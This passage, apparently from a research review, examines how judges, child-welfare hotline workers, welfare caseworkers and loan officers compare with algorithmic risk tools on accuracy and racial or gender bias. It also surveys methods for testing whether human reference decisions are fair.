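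| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool recommended detention | 7.0% | 19.1% | 12.1 points |
| Judge ordered detention | 45.0% | 59.5% | 14.5 points |

Judges detained four times as many people as the tool recommended. The racial gap in percentage points was slightly wider under the judges than under the tool, but the ratio was much smaller. The tool recommended detention for Black defendants at 2.7 times the rate for white defendants, while judges detained Black defendants at 1.3 times the rate for white defendants. These figures can support either the claim that judges correct the tool or the claim that they make it worse.

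Hochstedler Webb and colleagues also estimate that judges detained 39.7% of white defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants who would have attended court and not reoffended if released. These figures deserve less weight than the ones in the table because the records don't include whether anyone missed court or reoffended. The researchers inferred those outcomes with a statistical model that uses the tool's advice and the judge's decision as imperfect indicators.

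### Whether overrides improve on the algorithm

It is hard to tell whether an override was a mistake, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem). Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which partly gets around this problem. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and how those defendants behave helps researchers estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

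Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this approach on bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They compared misconduct among the people each judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit a crime. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides led to four more cases of misconduct without reducing the number of people jailed.

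By this standard, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. This is strong evidence against assuming that a judge's review improves decisions.

But some judges outperformed the algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, reports that the researchers collected extra details from case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. Adding these details made the better judges' decisions easier to predict and the worse judges' decisions harder to predict. The better judges therefore seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The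 worse judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict misconduct.

The study covered only 62 judges, so the better group would be about six people. It also measured accuracy, not fairness. A judge who beats the algorithm overall could still override it more harshly for one racial group, and a court that gave its most accurate judges more discretion would need to check for that.

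### A trial of the Public Safety Assessment

The best way to find out what a risk score adds is to show it to judges in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the first field trial to do this. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used checklist of nine risk factors, in 1,891 cases where the judge could choose between a signature bond (release on a promise to return), a small cash bond and a large one.

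Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the risk score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see it. Neither false positives nor false negatives changed significantly across race and gender. The trial therefore found no sign that the score made judges' decisions more or less fair.

The trial could have been too small to detect a modest effect, particularly on racial disparity. If each half had about 945 defendants and 30% of them committed misconduct, the margin of error for the difference in misconduct rates between the halves would be about 4 percentage points. For a change in the gap between two racial groups of equal size, it would be about 8 points. The Kentucky recommendation had effects of about that size on the racial gap in bail, and researchers needed more than 100,000 cases to measure them well.

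Some evidence from the trial also favours judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges' unaided decisions with the tool's recommendations and found that following the tool alone would have led to more false positives, meaning cases where cash bail was imposed unnecessarily.

### Replacing the judge in a simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. They trained a more sophisticated model on bail cases from New York City and simulated letting it decide who stayed in jail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" mostly meant failure to appear in court. The model could make these gains while also reducing racial disparities in detention.

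Judges erred partly because they paid too much attention to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people whose latest offence was minor, and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. Stricter judges detained extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the next-riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their inconsistency from case to case.

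Replacing the judges with such a model could reduce the racial disparity in release decisions but still leave a large one. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* tested a sophisticated algorithm, trained without data on race, in the same city. The algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The judges are hardly neutral either, since *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes two-thirds of the city's racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of equally risky people.

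The simulated gains also depend on judges following the model. Virginia's judges had a tool that could sort defendants by risk to some extent, but reoffending didn't clearly fall. A city that used the New York model only to advise judges, and let them override it as freely as judges do elsewhere, should expect a much smaller fall in crime than the simulated 24.7%.

### What discretion might be correcting

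Risk scores leave out a lot that a judge may know, such as that a defendant has just started drug treatment or that the latest charge involved threats against a witness. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study show that such knowledge can help, and the age results from Virginia show that judges also pursue legitimate aims unrelated to prediction.

Judges who override risk scores can also be defended on the ground that the algorithm's standard of success is biased. Most risk tools predict rearrest or reconviction, which depend on policing as well as on crime. If 300 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest half of these offenders in group A and 80% in group B, the rearrest rates are 15% and 24%. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate group B as much riskier. A judge who treats the groups alike will seem to predict less accurately than the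 tool, although the judge is right that both groups reoffend at the same rate.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how much this matters. They started with arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and used national surveys of crime victims and drug use to estimate how often each type of offence leads to an arrest. If one offence in ten leads to an arrest, 20 arrests imply 200 offences. They then spread the estimated undetected offences across the people in the arrest records and compared Black and white people's scores on four risk tools.

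Among people matched by age, sex and arrest record, Black people scored between 0.5 and 2.8 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points when people were matched by estimated offending instead. These figures are rough because they depend on applying national surveys to one Texas county and on assumptions about who committed unrecorded offences. But they show how a tool can look nearly unbiased when it is checked against arrest records that have the same bias.

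Using COMPAS data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if rearrests exaggerate Black defendants' risk, a fairness adjustment that seems to make a tool less accurate may not make it worse at predicting crime. By the same reasoning, a judge whose overrides look inaccurate when checked against rearrests may not be worse at predicting crime.

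This defence only works if overrides treat Black defendants more leniently than white defendants with the same score, because that is how a judge would correct for scores that exaggerate Black defendants' risk. Kentucky's judges, taken together, were less lenient towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score, as were Virginia's when defendants had high scores. Judges also see the arrest and conviction records that go into the scores, so they can easily pick up the same bias.

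The defence is also weaker when the predicted outcome is failure to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust that measure more because it depends less on where the police patrol. Biased arrests therefore undermine Kleinberg and colleagues' results less than they would undermine those of a tool that predicts only rearrest.

### The evidence in 2026

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They describe a 2019 analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, but it also reported that few of the studies were good.

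They also see no sign that judges rely too much on scores. Judges override them often, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, participants usually followed even a severely biased model. Judges have long experience and more at stake than those participants. The European rules' concern with automation bias may therefore be misplaced for judges, who are more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

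Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and most of the tools are simple checklists rather than modern machine-learning models. Judges might respond differently to a system that could read the whole case file and explain its recommendation.

### Overrides and deferral

All these tools advise judges, who decide every case, not just those with uncertain predictions. A judge who wrongly overrides confident predictions might still do well on borderline cases, where the tool gives little guidance and an extra fact about the defendant could be decisive.

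Kentucky's high-risk defendants are somewhat like deferred cases, because the state made no recommendation about them. Albright found no consistent racial gap in bail among them before or after the law. That is mildly reassuring, but judges still heard that these defendants were "high risk", and the state had withheld its advice because they seemed dangerous rather than because the tool was uncertain.

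The half of the Public Safety Assessment trial in which judges saw no score is more useful. Researchers could pick out the cases close to one of the tool's cut-offs, which a deferral system would probably send to a judge, and compare judges' errors on them for Black and white defendants. However, the judges decided these cases alongside their ordinary ones, and the galaxy experiment suggests that people may decide differently when they receive only the deferred cases. The whole trial also had only 1,891 cases, so there would be too few borderline ones to detect anything but a very large racial gap.

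## Records from child protection, welfare and lending

Kentucky's judges left a wider racial gap than their tool's recommendations would have, but hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have left a narrower one than their tool would have. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, these workers decide whether the county should investigate the family. Not investigating may leave a child in danger, but an investigation can be intrusive and frightening for parents who have done nothing wrong.

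Since August 2016, the workers have also had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it as an estimate of the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The tool calculates the score from county records, such as past welfare cases and criminal records, while the worker also knows what the caller said. A removal score of 18 or more makes an investigation "mandatory", although the worker can decide against one if a supervisor agrees.

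### When the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county found that faulty database queries had filled some of the tool's inputs with zeros, so workers had seen some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used 11,802 referrals to check whether workers' decisions followed the score they saw or the correctly calculated one.

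Workers were good at noticing when a displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Their extra concern was mostly justified, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They sent for investigation 66% of all referrals marked "mandatory" and 57% of those mistakenly marked that way. At lower levels, they hardly distinguished between correct scores and inflated ones.

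Workers could have produced this pattern without noticing any errors, since someone who ignored the score and just read the file would also investigate under-scored families more often. But workers did change their behaviour when the tool arrived. They investigated 71% of referrals that qualified as mandatory, up from 58% before. The rate was about the same for qualifying referrals that the glitch had given a low score, even though a low score can't have prompted the increase. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the kinds of calls that would explain it, so perhaps the families affected by the glitch were unusual.

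The tool made little difference to racial gaps in investigation rates. Rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among referrals that qualified as mandatory, rates rose for both groups, a little more for white children, and didn't vary with neighbourhood poverty. Allegheny workers therefore showed no sign of following the tool's harshest advice more readily for Black or poor families.

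### The tool alone, and workers with the tool

The county adopted the tool partly to reduce racial bias, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the researchers' summary of their own study. To test whether the tool did reduce bias, they compared workers' real decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score and nobody else.

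The county disputed the data, telling the researchers that its own analysts used a different dataset and different exclusions, and that the variable identifying individual children contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses with the county's new files in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| | Original analysis | Revised analysis |
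| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool alone: Black children investigated | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| Tool alone: white children investigated | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Tool alone: gap | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool: Black children investigated | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Workers with the tool: white children investigated | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Workers with the tool: gap | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone: accuracy | 51.0% | 48.4% |
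| Workers with the tool: accuracy | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The difference in the racial gap remained, but the accuracy comparison reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the workers or the tool is more accurate.

The cut-off could explain part of the difference between the tool's racial gap and the workers'. If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated 58% of all children, while workers investigated about 47% of the Black and white children. But a stricter cut-off probably wouldn't have closed the gap. If the county had investigated only the "mandatory" cases, which covered 26% of children, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of almost 12 points.

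A smaller gap doesn't prove better judgement either, since choosing families by lottery would have produced almost no gap. The workers' accuracy also differed less by race (by 5.8 points, compared with 13.6 for the tool alone), which counts in their favour. However, the researchers measured accuracy against the outcomes the tool predicts, and the decision whether to investigate affects those outcomes. The county is unlikely to remove a child from a family it never visits, so a decision not to investigate tends to look correct.

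The workers' aims also differed from the tool's prediction targets. In interviews, they described weighing the family's whole situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring the workers on the tool's targets to judging a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

The most useful comparison may be with the period before the county had a tool, when workers investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children in the revised data, a gap of 7.8 points. With the tool, the gap was 7.1 points. The workers kept the tool from widening the county's racial gap, but they hardly narrowed the existing one. The 17.9-point gap is for a policy of letting the tool decide alone, which nobody has adopted. That gap would matter a great deal if a county short of staff considered such a policy.

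Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the tool. They compared how decisions changed for different groups when it was introduced, and found that it reduced racial disparities in investigations, case openings and removals from home. Two of the three helped to develop the tool, which is a reason to want a replication. Both studies could be right, because a tool that would do worse than the workers on its own can still improve their decisions.

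### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They read out the new allegation and then, for randomly selected households, could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The teams had to agree on each decision and were free to ignore the score.

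The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool's developers had seen. They combined six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect into one index of harm. Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average improvement that was barely statistically significant. Hospital admissions with injuries fell by 21%, a drop that narrowly missed significance. The share of children with the worst results fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

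The effects on disparity are less certain. Without the tool, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, suffered more harm than other children. Those differences were 50% to 80% smaller with the tool, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because of an error in how the software handled the test.

Teams without the tool investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. Among children with below-median scores, the difference was 60 points. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. These results are weak evidence that the tool greatly reduced human bias, because only 170 of the children were Black and the smallest groups compared may have had as few as 23. The average referral named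 about two children, so 23 children could come from only ten or so families.

The teams seem to have got these results by judging new allegations better, rather than by following the scores. High-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than low-scoring ones, with or without the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. The teams' notes also referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current problem.

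They also simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under that policy, Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated considerably more often than they were by the teams, and children's health would probably have been no better. So the teams seem to have corrected for the tool's treatment of Hispanic and poor families, and seeing the score seems to have improved their own treatment of low-risk Black families. If that improvement is real, taking the score away would have made the teams' decisions less fair.

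A system that defers to people gives them no score for the cases it passes on. In Colorado, nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The workers found these cases difficult, but the model may have been unsure about different ones. Still, a county that hid the score in hard cases could lose most of the benefit.

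### Caseworkers and a model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam measured bias in how its caseworkers selected welfare applications for investigation and in how a model did. Caseworkers screen the applications and send suspicious ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city built the model, called Smart Check, to take over the screening. An employee would still check each application the model flagged, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

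Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the city's code, documents and test results. The model learned from past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which stated gender or ethnic background. The first version flagged many more people without Dutch nationality.

| First model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
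| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city measured fairness by the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. By the measure in the last row, it was harsher on Dutch applicants, because its flags against them were more often wrong.

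The caseworkers' selection was biased too, but differently. They were more likely to wrongly select women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Replacing them with the first model would therefore have shifted the burden of wrongful selection from Dutch to non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that this model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers.

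The city then adjusted the training data to give less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found suspicious and more to those they had cleared. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared on the earlier test data. But on live applications from June to August 2023, the new model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding problems, and the city shelved it that November.

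The new biases ran in the same directions as the caseworkers' biases. That could be a coincidence, but the way the city determined which flags were wrong may also have contributed. In the first test, experts re-examined applications with no consequences for the applicants. In the pilot, as in the caseworkers' ordinary process, a real investigation determined whether a flag was wrong. If investigators judge people differently when a case is live, that pattern would carry over to both the caseworkers and the new model.

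The comparison assumes that the investigators were fair. Suppose caseworkers refer 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have done nothing wrong. If investigators clear all 40 of the innocent Dutch applicants but only 30 of the innocent non-Dutch ones, the city will record 40 mistaken referrals of Dutch applicants and 30 of non-Dutch applicants. The caseworkers will look biased against Dutch applicants, when in fact the investigators were biased against non-Dutch applicants. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Its records show that the caseworkers and the model had different biases, but not which was fairer.

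### Loan officers who could see the model's reasons

Lending offers a firmer standard for judging decisions, because borrowers either repay or don't. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment, reported in *The Power of Disagreement*, in which evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. They varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants, and whether evaluators saw the reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

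Disagreeing with the algorithm helped only in some cases. Tian Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Overrides worked best when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Showing evaluators these reasons didn't make them disagree much more often, but it helped them judge when to disagree. Judges who override risk scores rarely get this help, since a score or risk level includes no reasoning for them to check.

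Lu also calls the decisions fairer, because the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without a significant increase in bad loans. Wrongful rejections harm good borrowers, but their number doesn't measure gaps between groups. It would have fallen even if every additional approval had gone to men.

A related experiment with a microloan company did examine gender. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators improved on the model only when they had both extensive information and the model's explanations. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates:

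| Who decided | Default rate |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with about 70 facts per applicant | 10.6% |
| Model alone with the same facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the same facts and the model's explanations | 3.1% |

An evaluator can lower the default rate just by rejecting more applicants, so these figures don't show how many good borrowers were refused. But the evaluators also narrowed the model's gender gap. The model had relied heavily on applicants' spending on online games, which men play more than women. Lu and Zhang found that the explanations prompted evaluators to reconsider and to connect unfamiliar facts, such as spending on games, with other facts the model had overlooked.

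Another possible reason is that the evaluators were themselves biased. *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, a study of microloan decisions, found that human evaluators favoured women, partly from preference and partly from mistaken beliefs about who would repay. If the gaming data counted against women, evaluators who favoured women would narrow the gap even if they never noticed the model's mistake.

Human review doesn't always improve lending. In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (*Rise of the Machines*, 2025) found that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come from the riskier and more complicated ones. A deferral system would probably send many of those loans to a person.

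### Information, time and feedback

In both child protection agencies, workers had information that the tool lacked. They knew what the caller had alleged, and in Allegheny they could also look up the correct records when the tool's inputs were wrong. The Colorado agency left the new allegation out of its model, partly to remind workers that their judgement still mattered. In small-business lending, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers added more to profits when they gathered "soft" information, which doesn't fit easily into a database.

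People can also improve on a model without extra information. The microloan evaluators had the same 70 or so facts as their model, and seeing how it had used those facts helped them. Allegheny's workers saw no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect this may even have helped, because a summary of the inputs could have discouraged workers from opening the original files and finding the errors.

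The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits who have always worked with a score may be less able to tell when it is wrong, so the results from Allegheny's first years may not last as experienced staff leave.

More time probably helps, but the Colorado teams did well even though about three-quarters of their discussions took less than 15 minutes. Kentucky's judges are just as quick but decide alone, whereas the Colorado teams divided up the record searches and had to persuade one another. Equity improved more with larger teams on some measures, although the county didn't assign team sizes at random. Chen and colleagues also found that mentally fatigued loan officers added less.

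Decision makers in every setting got incomplete feedback. A hotline worker may hear what an investigation found, but usually learns nothing more about a family the county decides not to visit unless someone calls again. The Colorado teams improved even though they couldn't see the hospital records that showed the improvement. Lenders eventually learn who repaid, and the evaluators in *Human-Algorithmic Bias* became less biased as repayments came in. But because of the selective labels problem, they could learn only from the loans they had approved.

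## How to test whether a human reference is fair

Amsterdam couldn't tell whether its caseworkers were biased, because the only check on them was the judgement of investigators who may have been biased too. Testing a human decision maker requires something to compare the decisions with, and a biased comparison can make a biased person look fair. Researchers have tried several comparisons, and each fails in some settings.

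### Matched cases

The simplest test is to show reviewers files that differ only in the group a person seems to belong to. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers job applications that were identical except for the name. Applications from "Lakisha" or "Jamal" got significantly fewer callbacks than those from "Emily" or "Greg". This test doesn't require knowing how good the applicants are, because identical applicants deserve the same response.

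Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, define the bias that such a test measures. For gender, it is

average score for the male versions − average score for the female versions.

To test its loan officers, a bank could make a male and a female version of each of 500 old applications and slip one version of each, chosen at random, into the ordinary queue. It would use only one because an officer who saw both might recognise the file and guess the purpose of the test.

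The two versions must not differ in anything else that matters, which requires care when the files are long. Isley and colleagues used language models to rewrite 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, changing pronouns, titles, words such as "son" and "daughter", and the names of fraternities and sororities. They also took each new name from a past applicant from the same country, so that changing the applicant's gender wouldn't seem to change their nationality.

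For hate speech, it is hard to produce two versions of a post that differ only in dialect, because rewriting a post from African American English (AAE) into another dialect may also change its tone. A company could keep the words and change the profile picture, but that would test for prejudice against the author. It would not detect a moderator who misreads the dialect, because that moderator would misread both versions.

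Matched-case tests also fail to detect rules that apply to everyone but hurt one group. In 1965 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many of its Black employees even though a diploma had little to do with job performance. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that this was illegal discrimination. A manager who applied the rule strictly would have passed a matched-case test, because changing the race on a file doesn't change whether the person has a diploma.

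Testing a model trained on staff decisions is cheaper than testing the staff, but it can suggest a bias the staff don't have. Isley and colleagues trained a model on real admissions scores, which ran from 4 to 20, and it scored male versions of applicants about 0.6 points lower than female versions. The difference nearly vanished when they trained models on fuller information about the applicants. So the admissions officers probably weren't biased against men, and the first model had used gender as a stand-in for something missing from its data.

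The same flaw can hide real bias. By Isley and colleagues' formula, if the officers had favoured men by 2 points, the model would have picked up about 1.8 points of that. Its own bias in favour of women would then have reduced the measured bias to about 1.2 points.

### Later outcomes

Sometimes a later event shows whether a decision was right. If a judge releases a defendant, a researcher can see whether the defendant misses court or is arrested again, and can then check whether the judge made more mistakes about one group than another. This test is limited by the problem of selective labels, which is that nobody finds out what the detained defendants would have done if released.

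Suppose a judge decides whether to release 100 white and 100 Black defendants. The court's records contain only the first three rows of this table. "Harmless" means that a defendant would have caused no trouble if released.

| | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 60 | 60 |
| Released, then missed court or were arrested | 12 (20%) | 6 (10%) |
| Detained | 40 | 40 |
| Detained but harmless | 32 | 6 |
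| Share of all harmless defendants detained | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

Harmless white defendants were four times as likely to be jailed as harmless Black ones, but an auditor with only the records would probably conclude that the judge was biased against Black defendants. The judge released the same share of each group, and the released Black defendants caused trouble half as often as the released white ones, which would suggest that Black defendants had to be safer to be released.

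The records would look the same if the auditor were right. If 12 of the detained white defendants and 36 of the detained Black defendants were harmless, the judge detained 20% of harmless white defendants and 40% of harmless Black defendants. Without further assumptions, the true share of harmless defendants detained could be anywhere from 0% to 45% for white defendants and from 0% to 43% for Black defendants, so the records provide almost no evidence about which group the judge treated worse.

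*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar ranges for cases where the judge knows things that aren't in the records. It derives exact answers only under stronger assumptions. One is that, among people with the same recorded facts, those the judge released were as likely to cause trouble as those the judge detained. This assumption is hard to justify if the judge also learned relevant facts from the defendant's lawyer.

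Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods that identify cases several decision makers consistently reject and fill in a bad outcome for each. That may be reasonable for training a model, but using it to test fairness means assuming that the decision makers were right.

Randomly showing judges a risk score doesn't solve the problem of selective labels either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which compares judges with the Public Safety Assessment, identifies it as the key challenge. The test works best where the outcome is observed whatever the decision, for example if every patient gets a follow-up scan regardless of what the radiologist decided.

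### Chance assignment of cases

Researchers can also use the chance assignment of cases, which they used to judge overrides of risk scores, to help measure discrimination. In New York City, a rota determines which bail judge is on duty when a defendant arrives, so judges who work the same shifts in the same court get similar defendants. Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. They wanted to compare release rates for white and Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again.

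Their method needs just one missing number for each group, which is the share of all its defendants who would commit misconduct if released. With that number,

share of harmless defendants released = share of all defendants released without misconduct ÷ (1 − group's misconduct rate).

In the example above, the judge released 48 of 100 white defendants without later misconduct. If 20% of all white defendants would commit misconduct, the judge released 48 of the 80 who would not, or 60%. If the rate for Black defendants is 40%, the judge released 54 of every 60 who would not, or 90%.

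If a judge released everyone, we could measure both misconduct rates directly. New York has no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from lenient ones. Suppose that among judges who release 80% of Black defendants, 32% of those released commit misconduct, and that among judges who release 90%, the figure is 36%. Extending a straight line through those points gives 40% for a judge who releases everyone. Because the rota assigns similar defendants to every judge, the 40% also applies to the strict judges' cases.

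White defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants in the same court at the same time. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 4.2 of those points, or 62%, came from judges treating people with the same potential for misconduct unequally. The rest reflected differences in risk. About 87% of judges treated the two groups unequally by this measure, and the disparity was larger among stricter judges and those who saw a smaller share of Black defendants.

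The 4.2-point disparity includes indirect discrimination like that in the Duke Power case, such as when a judge gives weight to a criminal record that partly reflects heavier policing. When the researchers compared only defendants with similar records and charges, the disparity shrank by 0.7 points. A matched-case test would probably miss those 0.7 points.

The extrapolation is the weakest step. If it put the misconduct rate for Black defendants in the example at 35% when the true rate was 40%, the estimated share of harmless Black defendants released would be 83% instead of 90%. There are also some defendants whom even the most lenient judge can't release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, so there would be no outcomes to extrapolate from.

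A single summary figure can also hide large gaps in opposite directions. Arnold and colleagues average the gap among harmless defendants with the gap among the others, weighting each by how common such defendants are. In the example, the judge releases harmless Black defendants 30 points more often than harmless white ones, and other Black defendants 45 points less often than other white ones. The weighted average is only 7.5 points in favour of Black defendants, so anyone who uses the method should report both gaps.

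A company that assigns deferred cases at random could use the same approach on its own staff. But if it sends all posts in one dialect to a specialist team, a difference between that team's decisions and those of other teams may be due to the posts rather than the reviewers.

### Agreement among experts

Where there are no later outcomes, agreement is a tempting substitute. If many experienced people would make the same decision about a case, they are probably right. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, turned this idea into a method for ordinary records, in which only one expert has decided each case:

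1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded facts.
2. Pick out the cases in which the model is nearly certain of the decision, for example at least 95% sure.
3. For each of these cases, estimate how the prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted for slightly more. Drop the case if the prediction depends mainly on one or a few experts.
4. Treat the experts' decisions on the remaining cases as correct, and use recorded outcomes for everything else.

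The third step matters because organisations rarely assign cases at random. If one hotline worker takes nearly all the night calls, the model may predict decisions on those calls with high confidence just because that worker is consistent.

The researchers tried the method on calls to a child abuse hotline. Workers treated some families as high risk although the recorded outcome, a child's removal from home, didn't reflect the danger. A model that learned from the workers' consistent decisions was significantly more precise on such cases. The method can also help with selective labels, since cases that every worker screens out never have a recorded outcome.

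However, agreement fails as a test of fairness when people share a bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that records of decisions can't be used to distinguish a correct shared belief from a mistaken one. If moderators remove 97% of death threats and 97% of harmless posts that contain a certain AAE phrase, they agree equally strongly in both cases, and both would count as expertise under the method.

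The method filters out milder bias. If moderators removed 70% of one group's harmless posts and 40% of another's, a model couldn't be 95% sure of either decision, so the method would use neither as a label. For the same reason, it filters out prejudices that only a few moderators hold, but not those that nearly everyone holds, which are also the hardest for a colleague to notice.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model of the experts' decisions predicts a particular result for each group. A large gap is a reason to look more closely, but it could reflect a real difference between the groups, and they say that no such check can settle the matter. This uncertainty matters because one version of their system defers the consistent cases to people. If the shared belief is a prejudice, the people who hold it will decide the cases it affects most.

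### Labelling as measurement

Survey researchers have long treated people's answers as imperfect measurements of something real. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply the same idea to labels. In simplified form, their model is

observed label = true value of the item + effect of the item's difficulty + annotator's own tendency + momentary noise.

The framework distinguishes the difficulty of an item, such as a blurry photo that everyone finds hard to label, from an annotator's stable tendencies, such as always being strict, and from noise, such as a single mislabelled photo after a bad night's sleep. For tasks on which reasonable people differ, it adds a term for how each annotator interprets each item, so it can treat disagreement as either error or a legitimate difference in interpretation.

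Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged whether each answer and its explanation made sense, without knowing whose they were.

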